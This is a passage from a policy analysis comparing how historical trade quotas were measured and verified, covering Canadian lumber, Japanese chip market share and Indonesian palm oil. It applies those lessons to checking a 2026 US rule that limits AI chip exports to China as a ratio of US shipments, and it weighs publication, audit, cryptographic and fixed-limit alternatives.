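| $336 to $355 | 5% | 2.5% | Region's share of 34% of expected US consumption |
| $316 to $335 | 10% | 3% | Region's share of 32% |
| $315 or less | 15% | 5% | Region's share of 30% |

British Columbia and Alberta, the largest exporters, chose Option A. Quebec, Ontario, Manitoba and Saskatchewan chose Option B, which had lower charges but strict quotas.

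Option A regions had no quota, but each had a monthly "trigger" volume. If a region exceeded it by up to 1 percent, Canada deducted the excess from the next month's trigger. If the excess was larger, the region's exporters paid an extra charge, equal to half the normal one, on everything they had shipped that month.

Certain companies were exempt from both options as long as they stayed within their own annual limits. The first time a company exceeded its limit by more than 0.5 percent, Canada would deduct the excess from the company's next annual limit. The deduction would be double the excess for the second offence and triple for the third, and the company would lose its exemption on the fourth.

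### Calculating a quota

Canada calculated the volumes every month with three formulas, which the United States' *Statement of the Case* (2007) sets out:

expected US consumption = (US consumption over 12 months ÷ 12) × seasonal factor

Option A trigger = expected US consumption × regional share × 1.1

Option B quota = expected US consumption × regional share × price factor

The 12 months end three months before the month in question, because the data take time to arrive. The seasonal factor adjusts for builders using more wood at some times of year. The price factor is 1 when lumber costs $336 or more, 32/34 in the next price band and 30/34 in the lowest.

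Quebec's quota for February 2007 shows how this worked. Foreign Affairs and International Trade Canada's *Softwood Lumber Exports Report* (2007) gives a price of $293 and expected US consumption of 4,641 million board feet. Quebec's share was 4.86 percent, according to the Government of Canada, and the low price made the price factor 30/34:

4,641 million × 0.0486 × 30/34 = 199 million board feet

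Anyone could do this sum at the time, because Canada published the price, the expected consumption and each region's exports online.

However, an average of past months is a poor forecast when consumption changes suddenly. Suppose Americans use 5,000 million board feet a month for a year, and then consumption drops to 4,000 million. Ignoring seasonal variation, expected consumption stays at 5,000 million for the first three months of the slump and doesn't reach 4,000 million until the fifteenth month. In the meantime, Canada's share of the market could grow well past the limit.

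The negotiators therefore added a correction in paragraph 14 of Annex 7D. If actual consumption in a quarter differed from expected consumption by more than 5 percent, Canada had to adjust expected consumption up or down by one-third of the difference in each month of a following quarter.

American house building was already in decline when the agreement took effect in October 2006, so the correction mattered immediately. The United States later calculated that Canada should have lowered expected consumption by 612.2 million board feet in the first quarter of 2007. This must be a monthly amount, because a difference that small over a whole quarter would not have reached the 5 percent threshold. With the correction, Quebec's February quota would have been:

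(4,641 million − 612.2 million) × 0.0486 × 30/34 = 173 million board feet

Canada didn't make the correction, which left Quebec's quota 26 million board feet too high in that month alone.

### The arbitration over the correction

The two governments had agreed to take disputes to the London Court of International Arbitration, before three arbitrators who were neither Canadian nor American. The United States requested arbitration in August 2007. According to its *Request for Arbitration* (2007), Canada had collected nearly $75 million too little from Option A regions in six months, and Option B regions had exceeded their quotas by hundreds of millions of board feet.

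Both sides agreed that Canada had not applied the correction to Option A and had applied it to Option B only from July 2007, but they disagreed about whether Canada had to apply it to Option A, or to Option B before that date.

The dispute over Option A was about the word "quotas". Paragraph 14 applies the correction to a quarter "for which quotas are being determined". Canada argued that only Option B regions have quotas, while Option A regions have triggers. The United States (2007) replied in its rebuttal that the agreement has a single definition of expected consumption, which both formulas use. It added that early drafts had put the correction in the annex on Option B, and that the negotiators had then moved it to a general annex. Canada thought the word "quotas" kept its original, narrower meaning after the move.

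Canada argued that the correction did not apply until July 2007 because "expected" consumption is forward-looking. The United States answered that nothing in the text gave Canada a nine-month grace period.

In March 2008, the arbitrators agreed with Canada that the correction did not apply to Option A, a finding that cleared British Columbia and Alberta and disposed of the $75 million claim. But they sided with the United States on Option B, finding that the correction had applied since January 1, 2007. The London Court of International Arbitration's *Award on Remedies* quotes their reasoning on timing, which was that the correction is backward-looking because it uses 12 months of past data, and that Canada could have calculated it from the start.

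The ruling did not require Canada to change its current calculations. Since July 2007, Canada had published Option B quotas with the paragraph 14 correction and Option A triggers without it. It continued to list expected consumption each month, noting that it applied the correction only for Option B quotas.

### The 2009 remedy

By the time of the ruling, Canada had been applying the correction to Option B for eight months. It argued that it had therefore cured the breach and owed nothing for the first half of 2007, since trade agreements usually require a country to stop a violation but not to compensate for past ones. The International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *The Softwood Lumber Arbitration and Retrospective Trade Remedies* (2009) called the agreement's text on this point "somewhat confusing".

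The arbitrators rejected Canada's argument in February 2009. Under general international law, a state that breaks an agreement has to undo the consequences, and they found nothing in the lumber agreement that clearly overrode that rule. They also objected that, on Canada's reading, either government could break the agreement throughout an arbitration and escape any penalty by stopping within 30 days of losing.

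The parties had agreed that Option B regions shipped 216 million board feet over their quotas. The United States proposed four ways to make up for it:

1. An extra 10 percent charge on Option B exports until it raised C$68.26 million
2. An extra charge of C$47.30 per thousand board feet until it raised C$110.5 million
3. Lower quotas, first cut to the level of actual exports and then reduced by the past excess
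4. The missing corrections to expected consumption, applied two years late

The arbitrators chose the first proposal because they thought extra charges would work better in the market conditions at the time. The lumber market had slumped, and the regions were shipping less than their quotas allowed. The fourth proposal seems the most natural, because it would have reversed the original error exactly, but lowering quotas that the regions weren't filling might not have reduced shipments to the United States at all.

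They calculated the amount by comparing the two options. Producers in Option B regions had exceeded their quotas, so in effect they had exported as freely as Option A producers but paid a charge of 5 percent instead of 15 percent. The 10-point difference, applied to exports of about C$638.8 million, came to C$63.9 million, and interest added C$4.36 million. Before interest, this was about C$296 for every thousand board feet over the quota, or most of the lumber's market price.

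Instead of imposing the charge, Canada offered the United States a single payment of C$46.7 million. The arbitrators had already decided against a lump sum because a continuing charge would give producers a reason to ship less. The United States responded with its own tariffs in April 2009, according to ICCA's *Award rendered in lumber conflict between US and Canada*. The arbitrators then ruled that the offer had not cured the breach, the US trade representative's office (USTR) announced. In late September, nearly three years after the breach began, the Government of Canada (2009) said it would comply.

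The same problem would arise with Nvidia, because a lower ceiling on future exports would not reduce its sales while its H200 shipments to China are halted.

### What the chip rule has and lacks

Steel and lumber limits could be checked mainly because they had published data, an agreed way to calculate US consumption, a rule for correcting that figure, and some way to settle disagreements.

| | Steel, 1982 | Lumber, 2006 | AI chips, 2026 |
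|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the US figure | Published trade and industry statistics | Published consumption estimates | The exporter's confidential sales records |
| Who calculates it | Independent forecaster | Canada, by an agreed formula | The exporter |
| Correction | Several revisions a year, then a final one each February | Quarterly, if the estimate is off by more than 5% | None |
| Second count of the shipments | US customs certificates | US customs entries with Canadian permit numbers | None that China has agreed to provide |
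| Disputes | Consultations between governments | Binding arbitration with public hearings | BIS decides, with little review by courts |

The chip rule also uses a formula, and in one respect it is better than the steel and lumber formulas. It is based on a count of chips that have already shipped, so it requires no forecast, and a slump in American demand cannot make the base wrong. BIS therefore avoided the problem that the steel limits solved with a forecaster and the lumber limits solved with a correction.

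An exporter that learns its certified US base was too high must report the error, but the rule does not specify whether BIS would then deduct the excess exports from the next licence, demand payment or do nothing. BIS still needs a way to deal with such errors, and could model it on the February deduction for steel or the rising penalties for exempt lumber companies.

The H200 export limit differs from the lumber limit most in the data available to check it. Canada and the United States compared their counts of lumber shipments every month. If the totals didn't match, they had to exchange records on individual exporters, and if necessary on individual shipments, until they did. This let them agree on a figure of 216 million board feet even though they disagreed about almost everything else. Analysts estimating the H200 export ceiling have no official figure to check their estimates against.

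Better data would not prevent every dispute. The lumber case depended on one word and a start date, even though experienced negotiators had worked on the agreement for months. BIS has left larger questions open in the clause that defines the ratio, including whether exports under separate licences are counted together.

### Why the comparison only goes so far

Steel and lumber limits protected American producers, who had strong reason to monitor them. A sawmill in Oregon lost sales if Quebec shipped too much, and it could press Washington to act. The American producers of the restricted chips, Nvidia and AMD, instead gain from a higher limit. The chip rule is meant to protect American chip buyers and the public, who have less direct reason to check the count and no access to it.

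The earlier limits were also agreements between governments with opposing interests. Canada wanted higher quotas than the United States did, so each had a reason to catch the other's mistakes. No other government is a party to the chip limit. China has no obligation to give BIS customs data, and BIS can approve exports above 50 percent without consent from anyone outside the US government. However, BIS does not need a foreign government's count, because both the American sales and the exports leave records in the United States.

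Publishing a base is also harder for chips. Every H200 comes from Nvidia, so a national total would be Nvidia's sales figure, whereas a national steel total covered dozens of companies and revealed little about any one of them. Statistical agencies often withhold totals that would reveal a single company's data. The chip rule is therefore closer to limits that rely on companies' reports of their own sales.

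Finally, a later charge on Canadian exports can more or less make up for excess lumber imports, which lower the price for a while and reduce American sawmills' income. The chip rule, however, is supposed to limit how much computing power China has, and if China received 100,000 chips too many, fining the exporter would not get them back.

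## Japanese chip and Indonesian palm oil rules tied to reported domestic sales

The steel and lumber limits were based on published statistics. In two other cases, the base figures came from companies' own reports, as they do under the January 2026 chip rule. The United States and Japan spent a decade measuring the foreign share of Japan's chip market. Both had data, but they counted different chips. Indonesia let companies export palm oil only if they proved they had sold some at home, but officials issued permits to companies that had not made those sales.

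### The 20 percent expectation

In 1984 American chipmakers made 83 percent of chip sales in the United States and 55 percent in Europe, but only 11 percent in Japan. They took this as evidence that Japan's market was closed and asked Washington to act. Irwin (1996), in *The U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Trade Conflict*, points out that the figures also fit a simpler explanation, that each country's producers dominated their home market and American companies did well elsewhere.

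The official text of the two governments' 1986 agreement, reproduced in The Wire China's *Japan US Semiconductor Agreement* (2024), promises foreign chipmakers practical help, such as product assessments, seminars and a research fellowship programme. The sales figure was in a secret letter, *The U.S.-Japan Agreement of 1986 on Semiconductor Products, Side Letter* (1986), in which Japan recognised the American industry's expectation that foreign companies' sales would reach "at least slightly above 20 percent" of the Japanese market in five years. Japan added that it considered this possible and would welcome it.

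The ambiguity began during the negotiations. *日米半導体協定をめぐる日米欧関係*, a lecture by the historian Takahashi based on Japanese diplomatic records, describes a dinner in Tokyo in May 1986 at which Japan's trade minister called the 20 percent figure "understandable". The US trade representative took this to mean that Japan accepted the figure.

The 20 percent figure was a target for foreign sales in Japan, whereas the 2026 rule sets a ceiling on American exports. But both require somebody to calculate a ratio from company sales:

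foreign share = foreign companies' chip sales in Japan ÷ all chip sales in Japan

The 1986 agreement did not say how to calculate the foreign share of Japan's chip market, so each government chose a formula that suited it. American chipmakers could use a low share to argue for more pressure on Japan, which wanted a high share to argue that its market was open. Under the 2026 rule, exporters similarly benefit from a high figure for US shipments because it raises their export limit.

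The choice of formula hardly mattered at first, because the foreign share in 1986 was far below 20 percent by both the American measure (8.6 percent) and the Japanese one (10.3 percent). In April 1987 President Reagan imposed 100 percent tariffs on $300 million of Japanese imports, and Bartl (1992), in *The 1991 U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Agreement*, attributes $165 million of that to poor market access.

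### Asking sellers and asking buyers

By the last quarter of 1990, the two measures were much further apart. Tech Monitor reported that the United States put the foreign share at 13.2 percent and Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) put it at 19 percent. Bartl values each percentage point at about $200 million in sales, which makes the difference worth almost $1.2 billion.

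The American figure came from World Semiconductor Trade Statistics, which collected shipment data from chipmakers. MITI surveyed 60 companies that used chips, according to *日米半導体産業組織の相互浸透と相補性に関する研究*, a research summary in the Japanese grants database KAKEN.

They disagreed about two kinds of chips:

- **Chips for a company's own use.** IBM was the world's largest chip producer in the mid-1980s, but it made chips for its own machines. MITI counted the IBM chips that went into computers made by IBM Japan. The American figure left them out because IBM had not sold them to another company.
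- **Chips sold under another company's brand.** A Japanese factory might make a chip that an American company sold under its own name. MITI counted it as foreign, and the United States did not.

The side letter gave each government some support. It referred to "sales" by "foreign capital-affiliated companies", which suggests that the seller's ownership mattered more than the factory's location. That favoured Japan on branded chips. But IBM's transfers of chips to a subsidiary were not "sales" in the ordinary sense.

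These two categories could account for the whole difference. Suppose, for example, that companies in Japan buy 1,000 chips. Foreign companies make and sell 130 of them, and Japanese factories make another 20 that American companies sell under their own brands. IBM also uses 50 of its own chips, which are not part of the 1,000.

- American method: 130 ÷ 1,000 = 13 percent
- Japanese method: (130 + 20 + 50) ÷ (1,000 + 50) = 19 percent

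The branded chips were already in the market total, so they only move from the Japanese side to the foreign side. IBM's own chips have to be added to both the numerator and the denominator.

Japanese companies also used chips they made themselves. KAKEN estimated that these made up about 26 percent of Japanese chip shipments in the late 1980s, but could not establish how MITI's survey treated them. If 260 of the 1,000 chips in the example were Japanese companies' own, and the survey left them out while counting IBM's, the foreign share would rise from 19 to 25 percent.

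The choice of companies in a survey can also distort the result. By mid-1989 Japan's five largest electronics companies were buying 20 percent of their chips from foreign suppliers, but that figure excluded their many subcontractors. An Intel spokesman told Bartl that more than half of Japan's chip consumption took place outside the large companies. If large companies used half of the chips and bought 20 percent of theirs from foreign suppliers, while the rest bought 8 percent, the national share would be 14 percent. A survey that covered mainly large companies would give a figure closer to 20 percent.

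### The two formulas of 1991

Measurement was one of the four main issues when the governments negotiated a new agreement in 1991. They accepted that each would publish its own formula, and built both from shared data.

Many foreign chipmakers reported their Japanese sales directly to the US government, and the US and Japanese governments verified the data together. MITI supplied the total market size, so neither government could calculate the foreign share from its own figures alone.

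| Type of chip | American formula | Japanese formula |
|---|---|---|
| Sold by a foreign chipmaker to a buyer in Japan | Foreign | Foreign |
| Made in Japan by an American company for its own use | Left out | Foreign |
| Made by a Japanese company under an American brand | Not foreign | Foreign |

A note in *Japan-United States* (1992), the published text of the new arrangement, also requires foreign sales and the total market to be valued on the same basis when calculating the foreign share. Suppose foreign chipmakers sell chips to distributors for $15 million, and the distributors resell them for $18 million in a market where users spend $100 million in total. The foreign share is 18 percent if the foreign chips are valued at the price users paid, but 15 percent if they are valued at the chipmakers' price. The 2026 chip rule avoids this problem by measuring chips in computing power instead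 of dollars.

After 1991 the results moved closer together:

| Period | American figure | Japanese figure | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 8.6% | 10.3% | 1.7 |
| October to December 1990 | 13.2% | 19.0% | 5.8 |
| July to September 1992 | 15.9% | 17.7% | 1.8 |
| July to September 1995 | 26.2% | 27.0% | 0.8 |
| October to December 1995 | 29.6% | 30.2% | 0.6 |

The 1992 figures come from Tech Monitor, and those for 1995 from the Los Angeles Times' *Foreign Share of Japan Chip Market Sets Record*.

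Most of the change was in Japan's figure, which Bartl says fell from 19 percent before the 1991 agreement to 16 percent immediately afterwards. When the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers, recalculated the American figure for the end of 1990 under the new formula, it rose only from 13.2 to 14.0 percent.

This is good evidence that the definitions had caused only part of the disagreement. The new Japanese formula still counted chips for own use and branded chips, yet the gap shrank by about two-thirds. The part that shared data removed probably came from differences between the old surveys. The governments still disagreed by about two percentage points over which chips should count.

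A gap of about two points between the American and Japanese formulas could still determine whether Japan met the target. The 1991 agreement extended the deadline to the end of 1992, and the American figure reached 20.2 percent in the last quarter of that year. It then fell for two quarters, to 19.2 percent in April to June 1993, according to the Los Angeles Times' *TECHNOLOGY* (1993). If the gap was still about 1.8 points, the Japanese formula would have given 21 percent for that quarter, putting Japan above the target on its own formula but below it on the American one.

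The governments also did not agree on what would follow from a shortfall. American chipmakers called the 20 percent share a commitment, while Japan called it a target. According to Irwin, the agreement described the figure as "neither a guarantee, a ceiling, nor a floor". The argument over measurement had lost most of its importance by 1995, when both formulas gave a share of about 30 percent.

### Indonesia's domestic market obligation

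Indonesia is the world's largest producer of palm oil, which most Indonesian households use for cooking. World prices rose sharply in 2021, and by early 2022 many Indonesian shops had run out of cooking oil because producers could earn more by exporting. The government capped retail prices in January 2022. It also introduced a domestic market obligation, which let companies export only if they had sold a certain amount of palm oil at home.

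The obligation started at 20 percent of a company's export volume. The trade ministry raised it to 30 percent on March 10 and replaced it with higher export charges about a week later. In May, the ministry brought the obligation back as a multiplier that set how many tonnes a company could export for each tonne it had sold at home.

export allowance = proven domestic sales ÷ required percentage, or proven domestic sales × multiplier

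For a company that had sold 20,000 tonnes at home, the allowance changed as follows:

| Rule in force | Percentage or multiplier | Export allowance |
|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | 20% | 100,000 tonnes |
| From March 10, 2022 | 30% | About 66,700 tonnes |
| After the export ban of April and May 2022 | 5 times | 100,000 tonnes |
| July 2022 | 7 times | 140,000 tonnes |
| From August 2022 | 9 times | 180,000 tonnes |
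| From January 2023 | 6 times | 120,000 tonnes |
| From May 2023 | 4 times | 80,000 tonnes |

By comparison, the 2026 chip rule has a multiplier of one-half.

To get an export permit in early 2022, a company had to prove its domestic sales with documents such as orders, delivery records and tax invoices. These documents could show that a refinery had sold oil to a distributor, but not that the oil had reached a shop.

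In early March the trade minister said that companies had supplied about 570,000 tonnes under the obligation since mid-February, just over 20 percent of the approximately 2.8 million tonnes approved for export. The reported supply was well above the roughly 330,000 tonnes of cooking oil that the ministry thought Indonesians needed each month, but shops were still short of oil. Some of it may have been hoarded or smuggled, but the shortage also gave officials a strong reason to check whether the reported sales had taken place.

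Companies had a strong financial motive to avoid real domestic sales because the government also fixed the price of crude palm oil at 9,300 rupiah per kilogram. If the market price was 15,000 rupiah, a company lost 5,700 rupiah on every kilogram it sold under the obligation, or 114 billion rupiah (about $8 million) on 20,000 tonnes. A company that obtained a permit without making those sales avoided the loss and could still export 100,000 tonnes.

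### The permit cases

In April 2022 Indonesian prosecutors arrested the trade ministry's director general of foreign trade and an executive from each of three large palm oil groups, Wilmar, Musim Mas and Permata Hijau. They arrested an outside adviser to the ministry in May. Prosecutors said the ministry had approved exports by companies that had not met the domestic obligation.

A Jakarta court convicted all five in January 2023 and gave them prison sentences of one to three years. The Supreme Court later increased the sentences to between five and eight years.

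The case against the companies took longer. In March 2025 a Jakarta court found that the three groups had done what prosecutors described but that it was not a crime. The following month prosecutors arrested the judges on suspicion of taking bribes for that decision. In September the Supreme Court overturned the decision and held the companies liable for about 17.7 trillion rupiah (roughly $1.1 billion). By late October prosecutors had passed about 13.2 trillion rupiah of that to the finance ministry. In December a court sentenced the arrested judges to more than ten years in prison.

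These penalties came more than three years after the exports, too late to relieve the 2022 cooking oil shortage. The government's immediate response was to ban exports of cooking oil and most other palm oil products from April 28 to May 23, 2022, even by companies that had met the obligation. Storage tanks filled up, and the price farmers received for palm fruit fell sharply.

When exports resumed, the government relied less on companies' documents. Producers had to record bulk cooking oil in an electronic system that tracked it through distributors to retailers. For a time, the government also let companies export without proof of domestic sales if they paid an extra $200 per tonne. Customs officers could check that payment without information about the domestic market.

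### Which failure is more likely with AI chips

Exporters have less reason to fake domestic sales under the chip rule than they had in Indonesia. Under Indonesia's original 20 percent obligation, each tonne of falsely reported domestic sales allowed five tonnes of exports, while each falsely reported American chip sale allows only half a chip to be exported. Nvidia also earns the normal price on its American sales, so faking them would not save it from selling at a loss. Chips are also easier to trace than cooking oil, because an H200 has a serial number and usually stays in one data centre for years, whereas a household soon uses up its oil.

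An exporter's position relative to the limit matters even more. Suppose one chipmaker has shipped 1,700,000 chips to American customers and another has shipped 100,000. Each wants to export 75,000 chips to a Chinese buyer, which requires 150,000 domestic shipments. The first chipmaker has more than eleven times the shipments it needs and gains nothing from a false entry. The second is 50,000 short, so it has a motive to count chips that went abroad inside American-made servers, or to accept a questionable buyer's promise to use the chips in the United States.

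Nvidia's US base is probably well above what its approved exports require, so the Japanese problem is the greater risk in its case. The definitions BIS has left open can change the result by hundreds of thousands of chips, even if every reported sale is real.

Such a disagreement would also be harder to notice than the one over Japan's chip market. MITI and the US government each published a share, so anyone could see that the figures, 13.2 and 19 percent, differed. BIS receives only one figure, from the exporter. If Nvidia counted a disputed group of chips and explained its method only in a confidential application, outsiders would not know there was anything to dispute. BIS might not know either unless it asked the buyers for their own counts.

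AMD is more exposed to the Indonesian problem, since BIS has approved far more of its chips for export than outside estimates of its US sales would allow. Even so, AMD is unlikely to invent sales on a large scale, because its accounts would lack the matching revenue. A more likely failure is that officials let chips leave before seeing proof of the sales, on a promise to certify the ratio later.

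## Choosing a limit that can be checked

The next rule could keep the 50 percent ratio and make the US figure easier to check, or it could set a limit that needs no US figure. Keeping the ratio would preserve the link between exports and American supply. A limit on exports alone would be much easier to enforce, because BIS already has the licences and export filings it would need.

### Publishing the US base late, rounded or as a range

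Publishing the US total after a delay would keep a chipmaker's recent sales from its competitors and weaken the check only slightly, because the cumulative total falls only if it is corrected. If BIS announced in mid-2027 that American customers had received 1,700,000 H200s by mid-2026, anyone could calculate that Nvidia's current export ceiling was at least half that number, or 850,000.

Rounding the published base would also do little harm. The ceiling is half the base, so if BIS always rounded the base down to the nearest 100,000, the true ceiling would be at most 50,000 chips above half the published figure. Outside estimates of the H200 ceiling range from about 535,000 to 1 million, so a rounded figure would still remove about nine-tenths of the uncertainty.

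A range is less useful, but it may be enough. With a published range of 1.5 million to 2 million US shipments, exports below 750,000 would comply and exports above 1 million would not. BIS could also publish a single minimum. A figure of "more than 1.2 million" would be enough to show that the 579,868 Nvidia chips it has approved are within the limit.

Publishing only the ratio can still reveal a company's US shipments. If BIS announced that Nvidia's approvals came to 34.1 percent of its US shipments, anyone with the House committee's records could divide the approved total, 579,868, by 0.341 and get US shipments of about 1.7 million. If BIS instead announced "30 to 40 percent," the same calculation would show only that US shipments were between about 1.45 million and 1.93 million.

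All of these options also require a published export count. Publishing the count lets buyers, competitors and analysts notice a figure that looks too high, which they can't do now, but it doesn't prevent an exporter from counting the wrong chips.

How much a published total would reveal depends on the age of the chip. Rivals would learn little about Nvidia's current business from an H200 total. For a chip still in heavy demand, they could work out recent sales from the difference between two published totals, so a longer delay before publication would be reasonable. Because the law restricts what BIS may release from licence files, the simplest approach would be to make exporters publish the total themselves as a condition of case-by-case review.

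### A base confirmed by an accountant

An independent accountant could examine the exporter's ledger, get matching records from server makers and large buyers, and report to BIS. The public would learn only whether the base was large enough.

BIS could adapt the independence test it already applies to chip-testing laboratories and use it for accountants. A laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, own no stake in any party to the sale and gain nothing from the export except its testing fee. However, the exporter chooses and pays the laboratory. An accountant hired in the same way would have some reason to be lenient, and BIS could reduce that risk by choosing the accountant itself.

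The rule would have to specify how much work the accountant does. Under American professional standards, an accountant who conducts an examination gives an opinion on whether the figure is right. A review involves less work and gives less assurance. In an "agreed-upon procedures" engagement, the accountant carries out a list of checks and gives no opinion. An exporter could then truthfully say that an accountant had checked its figure, even though no accountant had given an opinion on whether it was right.

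Accountants also disregard errors too small to matter, and 5 percent is a common rule of thumb. If the certified base is 1,700,000, a 5 percent error leaves 1,615,000, far more than the 1,159,736 that Nvidia's approvals require. If the certified base is 1,200,000, the same error leaves 1,140,000, which is below the requirement, so the error hides a breach. BIS should therefore ask whether the base is at least the break-even base, and let the accountant set the tolerance based on that threshold.

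An accountant can't decide whether the base should include a refunded chip or one rented to a Shanghai company, but would have to record which definition the exporter used. BIS could publish that definition without publishing any sales figures. This would prevent a repeat of the dispute over Japan's chip market, in which two governments used different formulas for years.

### Proving the ratio without revealing the totals

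Cryptography offers a way to prove that exports are within the limit while keeping both totals secret. The method relies on a commitment, a coded version of a number that hides the number but prevents its owner from changing it later. Some commitments also allow arithmetic on the hidden numbers.

Let *U* be the US base and *E* the export count. Exports are within the limit when *E* ≤ 0.5 × *U*, which is the same as *U* − 2*E* ≥ 0. The proof would work as follows:

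1. The exporter publishes a commitment to *U* and a commitment to *E*.
2. Anyone can combine the two into a commitment to *U* − 2*E*, without learning any of the three numbers.
3. The exporter publishes a range proof, which shows that the hidden result is zero or more, and below some very large maximum.
4. Anyone can check the proof with a computer.

If the base is 1,700,000 and exports are 579,868, the hidden result is 540,264 and the proof succeeds. With the same exports and a base of 1,000,000, the result is −159,736 and the exporter can't produce a valid proof.

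The exporter chooses the numbers, however, so a proof based on 500,000 imaginary chips is as valid as one based on real chips. To guard against this, large buyers could publish commitments to the number of chips they received at US sites. Combining these would give a commitment to the buyers' total, which the exporter could not inflate alone. BIS would still have to inspect some chips and rule out double counting.

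The mathematics is mature. The cryptocurrency Monero has used range proofs since 2017 to hide the amounts people pay each other, and employers in Boston have used a related method to calculate pay gaps without showing anyone their payrolls. No government is known to have enforced an export limit this way, so BIS would have to design the reporting system, publish a standard and run a trial. The most common range proofs depend on a mathematical problem that a large quantum computer could solve, so a system meant to last would need newer, larger proofs.

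The need for such a proof is also unclear, since BIS receives the totals anyway and could announce whether the exporter is within the limit. A cryptographic proof would mainly help Congress and the public, who would no longer have to trust BIS's announcement. It would also make it harder for BIS to quietly approve exports above 50 percent, because the exporter's proof would fail.

### A fixed number for all exports

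With a fixed limit, BIS adds up the chips it has licensed and stops issuing licenses when the total reaches the limit, so it needs no American sales figures. Officials reportedly considered an overall limit of one million H200s for China, but the January rule does not include one.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), the worldwide licensing scheme that BIS never enforced, shows how a fixed limit could work. It gave most countries outside a group of close allies 790 million TPP each for 2025 to 2027, equivalent to about 49,900 H200s. A country could double its allocation by giving the US government certain assurances. (China was not eligible and remained under the presumption of denial.)

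Three features of that design would solve problems in the ratio limit:

- BIS would have counted chips when it licensed them, so unused approvals could not pile up beyond the limit.
- It would have posted on its website whether a country had used up its allocation.
- Once a country had done so, BIS would have reviewed further applications under a "policy of denial", which is stricter than a presumption.

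The main gap was an exemption for small orders. A buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H200s, without a licence and without using any of the national allocation. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) predicted that the overwhelming majority of chip orders would fall under this exemption. Thirty front companies that each ordered 1,700 chips could have obtained 51,000, slightly more than one country's allocation. A fixed limit for China should have no such exemption. Smuggled chips would not be counted under any of these limits.

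The limit should be in TPP, because a fixed number of chips provides more computing power as chips improve. One million H200s have about 15.8 billion TPP, while one million of Nvidia's newer B200s have about 36 billion. A limit of 15.8 billion TPP would allow only about 440,000 B200s.

Exporters give up little secrecy under a fixed limit, since a running total shows their sales to China but not their US sales. The limit could restrict some exporters' trade more than others', however. Nvidia could use up the whole limit before AMD applied, so BIS would have to divide it between them or accept applications in order. AMD would probably still prefer a fixed limit to the present rule, which allows it perhaps 16,000 to 53,000 MI325Xs.

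BIS would also have to justify the limit, and companies would lobby over it. BIS could calculate the limit once from the US base. If it judged half of American shipments to be about 750,000 H200s, it could set the limit at about 11.9 billion TPP. Companies and analysts would then dispute the base only when BIS set the limit, not with every application.

### A fixed number per customer

A per-customer limit, like the 75,000 chips that officials apparently allowed each Chinese buyer, is as easy to check as an overall limit if BIS defines the customer. The AI Diffusion Rule did this well in its exemption for small orders, which defined the buyer as the ultimate parent company and counted shipments from all exporters together. Under that definition, Tencent's approvals would be twice the limit, whoever made the chips.

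The buyer also had to certify that it had not reached its annual limit and notify BIS when it did, so exporters didn't need to know what their competitors had shipped.

The rule gave approved data centre companies a larger limit that rose on a published schedule. A company could have up to 633 million TPP in a country in the first quarter of 2025 (about 40,000 H200s) and up to 5.06 billion in 2027 (about 320,000 H200s). Failed chips and chips the company had sold did not count. That makes sense if the aim is to limit how much computing power a company has, but a dishonest company could report working chips as broken to make room for more.

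Hidden ownership is the easiest way around a per-customer limit. If one group controls three companies that appear unrelated, it can obtain 225,000 chips under a limit of 75,000 per customer. A buyer can also rent or resell its chips to another company after they arrive.

### A ratio based on installed computing power

The AI Diffusion Rule also contained ratio limits. They applied to companies from the United States and 18 allies that wanted "universal" approval, which would have let them install chips in most of the world without a separate licence for each shipment. The intended users were large cloud companies. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) explains the three shares, which the rule measured in TPP and applied to everything that a company, its parents and its subsidiaries owned:

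| Location of the chips | Maximum share of the company's computing power | Example: a company with 1,000,000 identical chips |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the United States (American companies only) | 50% | 500,000 |
| Outside the United States and the 18 allies | 25% | 250,000 |
| In any one country outside that group | 7% | 70,000 |

The 50 percent limit here is looser than the one in the January 2026 rule. It would have let a cloud company install one chip abroad for every chip at home, whereas the January rule lets a chipmaker export one chip to China for every two it ships to US customers.

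These ratios were easier to check because one company knew both totals. The rule also required much more reporting than the January rule does. Every February 1 and August 1, an approved company had to give BIS a count of its chips at each facility, its total computing power and the number of chips it had lost, resold or retired. It had to give 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries and 180 days' notice before any chips went to a data centre in a new location. It also had to keep records for five years and cooperate with audits of its records and buildings.

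If the large American cloud companies had joined, their reports would have given BIS an independent count of most of the AI chips in the United States. BIS could have compared that count with the US base that Nvidia certifies.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the withdrawal on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying. Its *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) objected to the burden on companies and the diplomatic cost of giving dozens of countries "second-tier status". Jeffrey Kessler told enforcement staff not to apply the rule, and BIS formally rescinded it in November 2026. The first facility counts were not due until August 2025, so nobody knows how accurate they would have been.

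Outside critics also focused on the burden. Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* called the effect of the 25 and 7 percent shares "government-mandated global compute scarcity". The 7 percent share was especially tight, since a company would have needed more than 1.4 million chips worldwide to install 100,000 in India.

A ratio of installed chips can also change without any exports. Suppose an American company has 500,000 chips at home and 500,000 abroad, exactly at the 50 percent limit. If it retires 100,000 old chips at home, its total falls to 900,000 and it may have only 450,000 abroad, so it is 50,000 over. The company would therefore have a reason to keep obsolete chips plugged in. The rule measured the share only on the two reporting dates, so a company could exceed the limit for months and return to it in time for the next date.

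An installed ratio for China would match BIS's stated purpose better than the present limit, because it could include Chinese-made chips and the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. But Chinese data centre owners do not have to report to BIS, and outside estimates differ too much to enforce a limit. *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong*, from ITIF, a Washington think tank that favours the sales, gives China about a quarter of the world's computing capacity and the United States 44 percent, which would put China at 57 percent of the US level. Epoch AI's survey of AI supercomputers, which CNAS used for its US share, implies 19 percent. The estimates differ partly because ITIF's figures cover data centres in general. If the limit were 50 percent, China would be over it by ITIF's figures and far below it by Epoch AI's.

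The current administration looks unlikely to revive the AI Diffusion Rule's ratios. The Commerce Department called the rule "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous" when it denied reports that it was bringing the rule back, according to 3DTested's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*. BIS could still adopt the twice-yearly facility counts without the ratios.

### How the limits change over time

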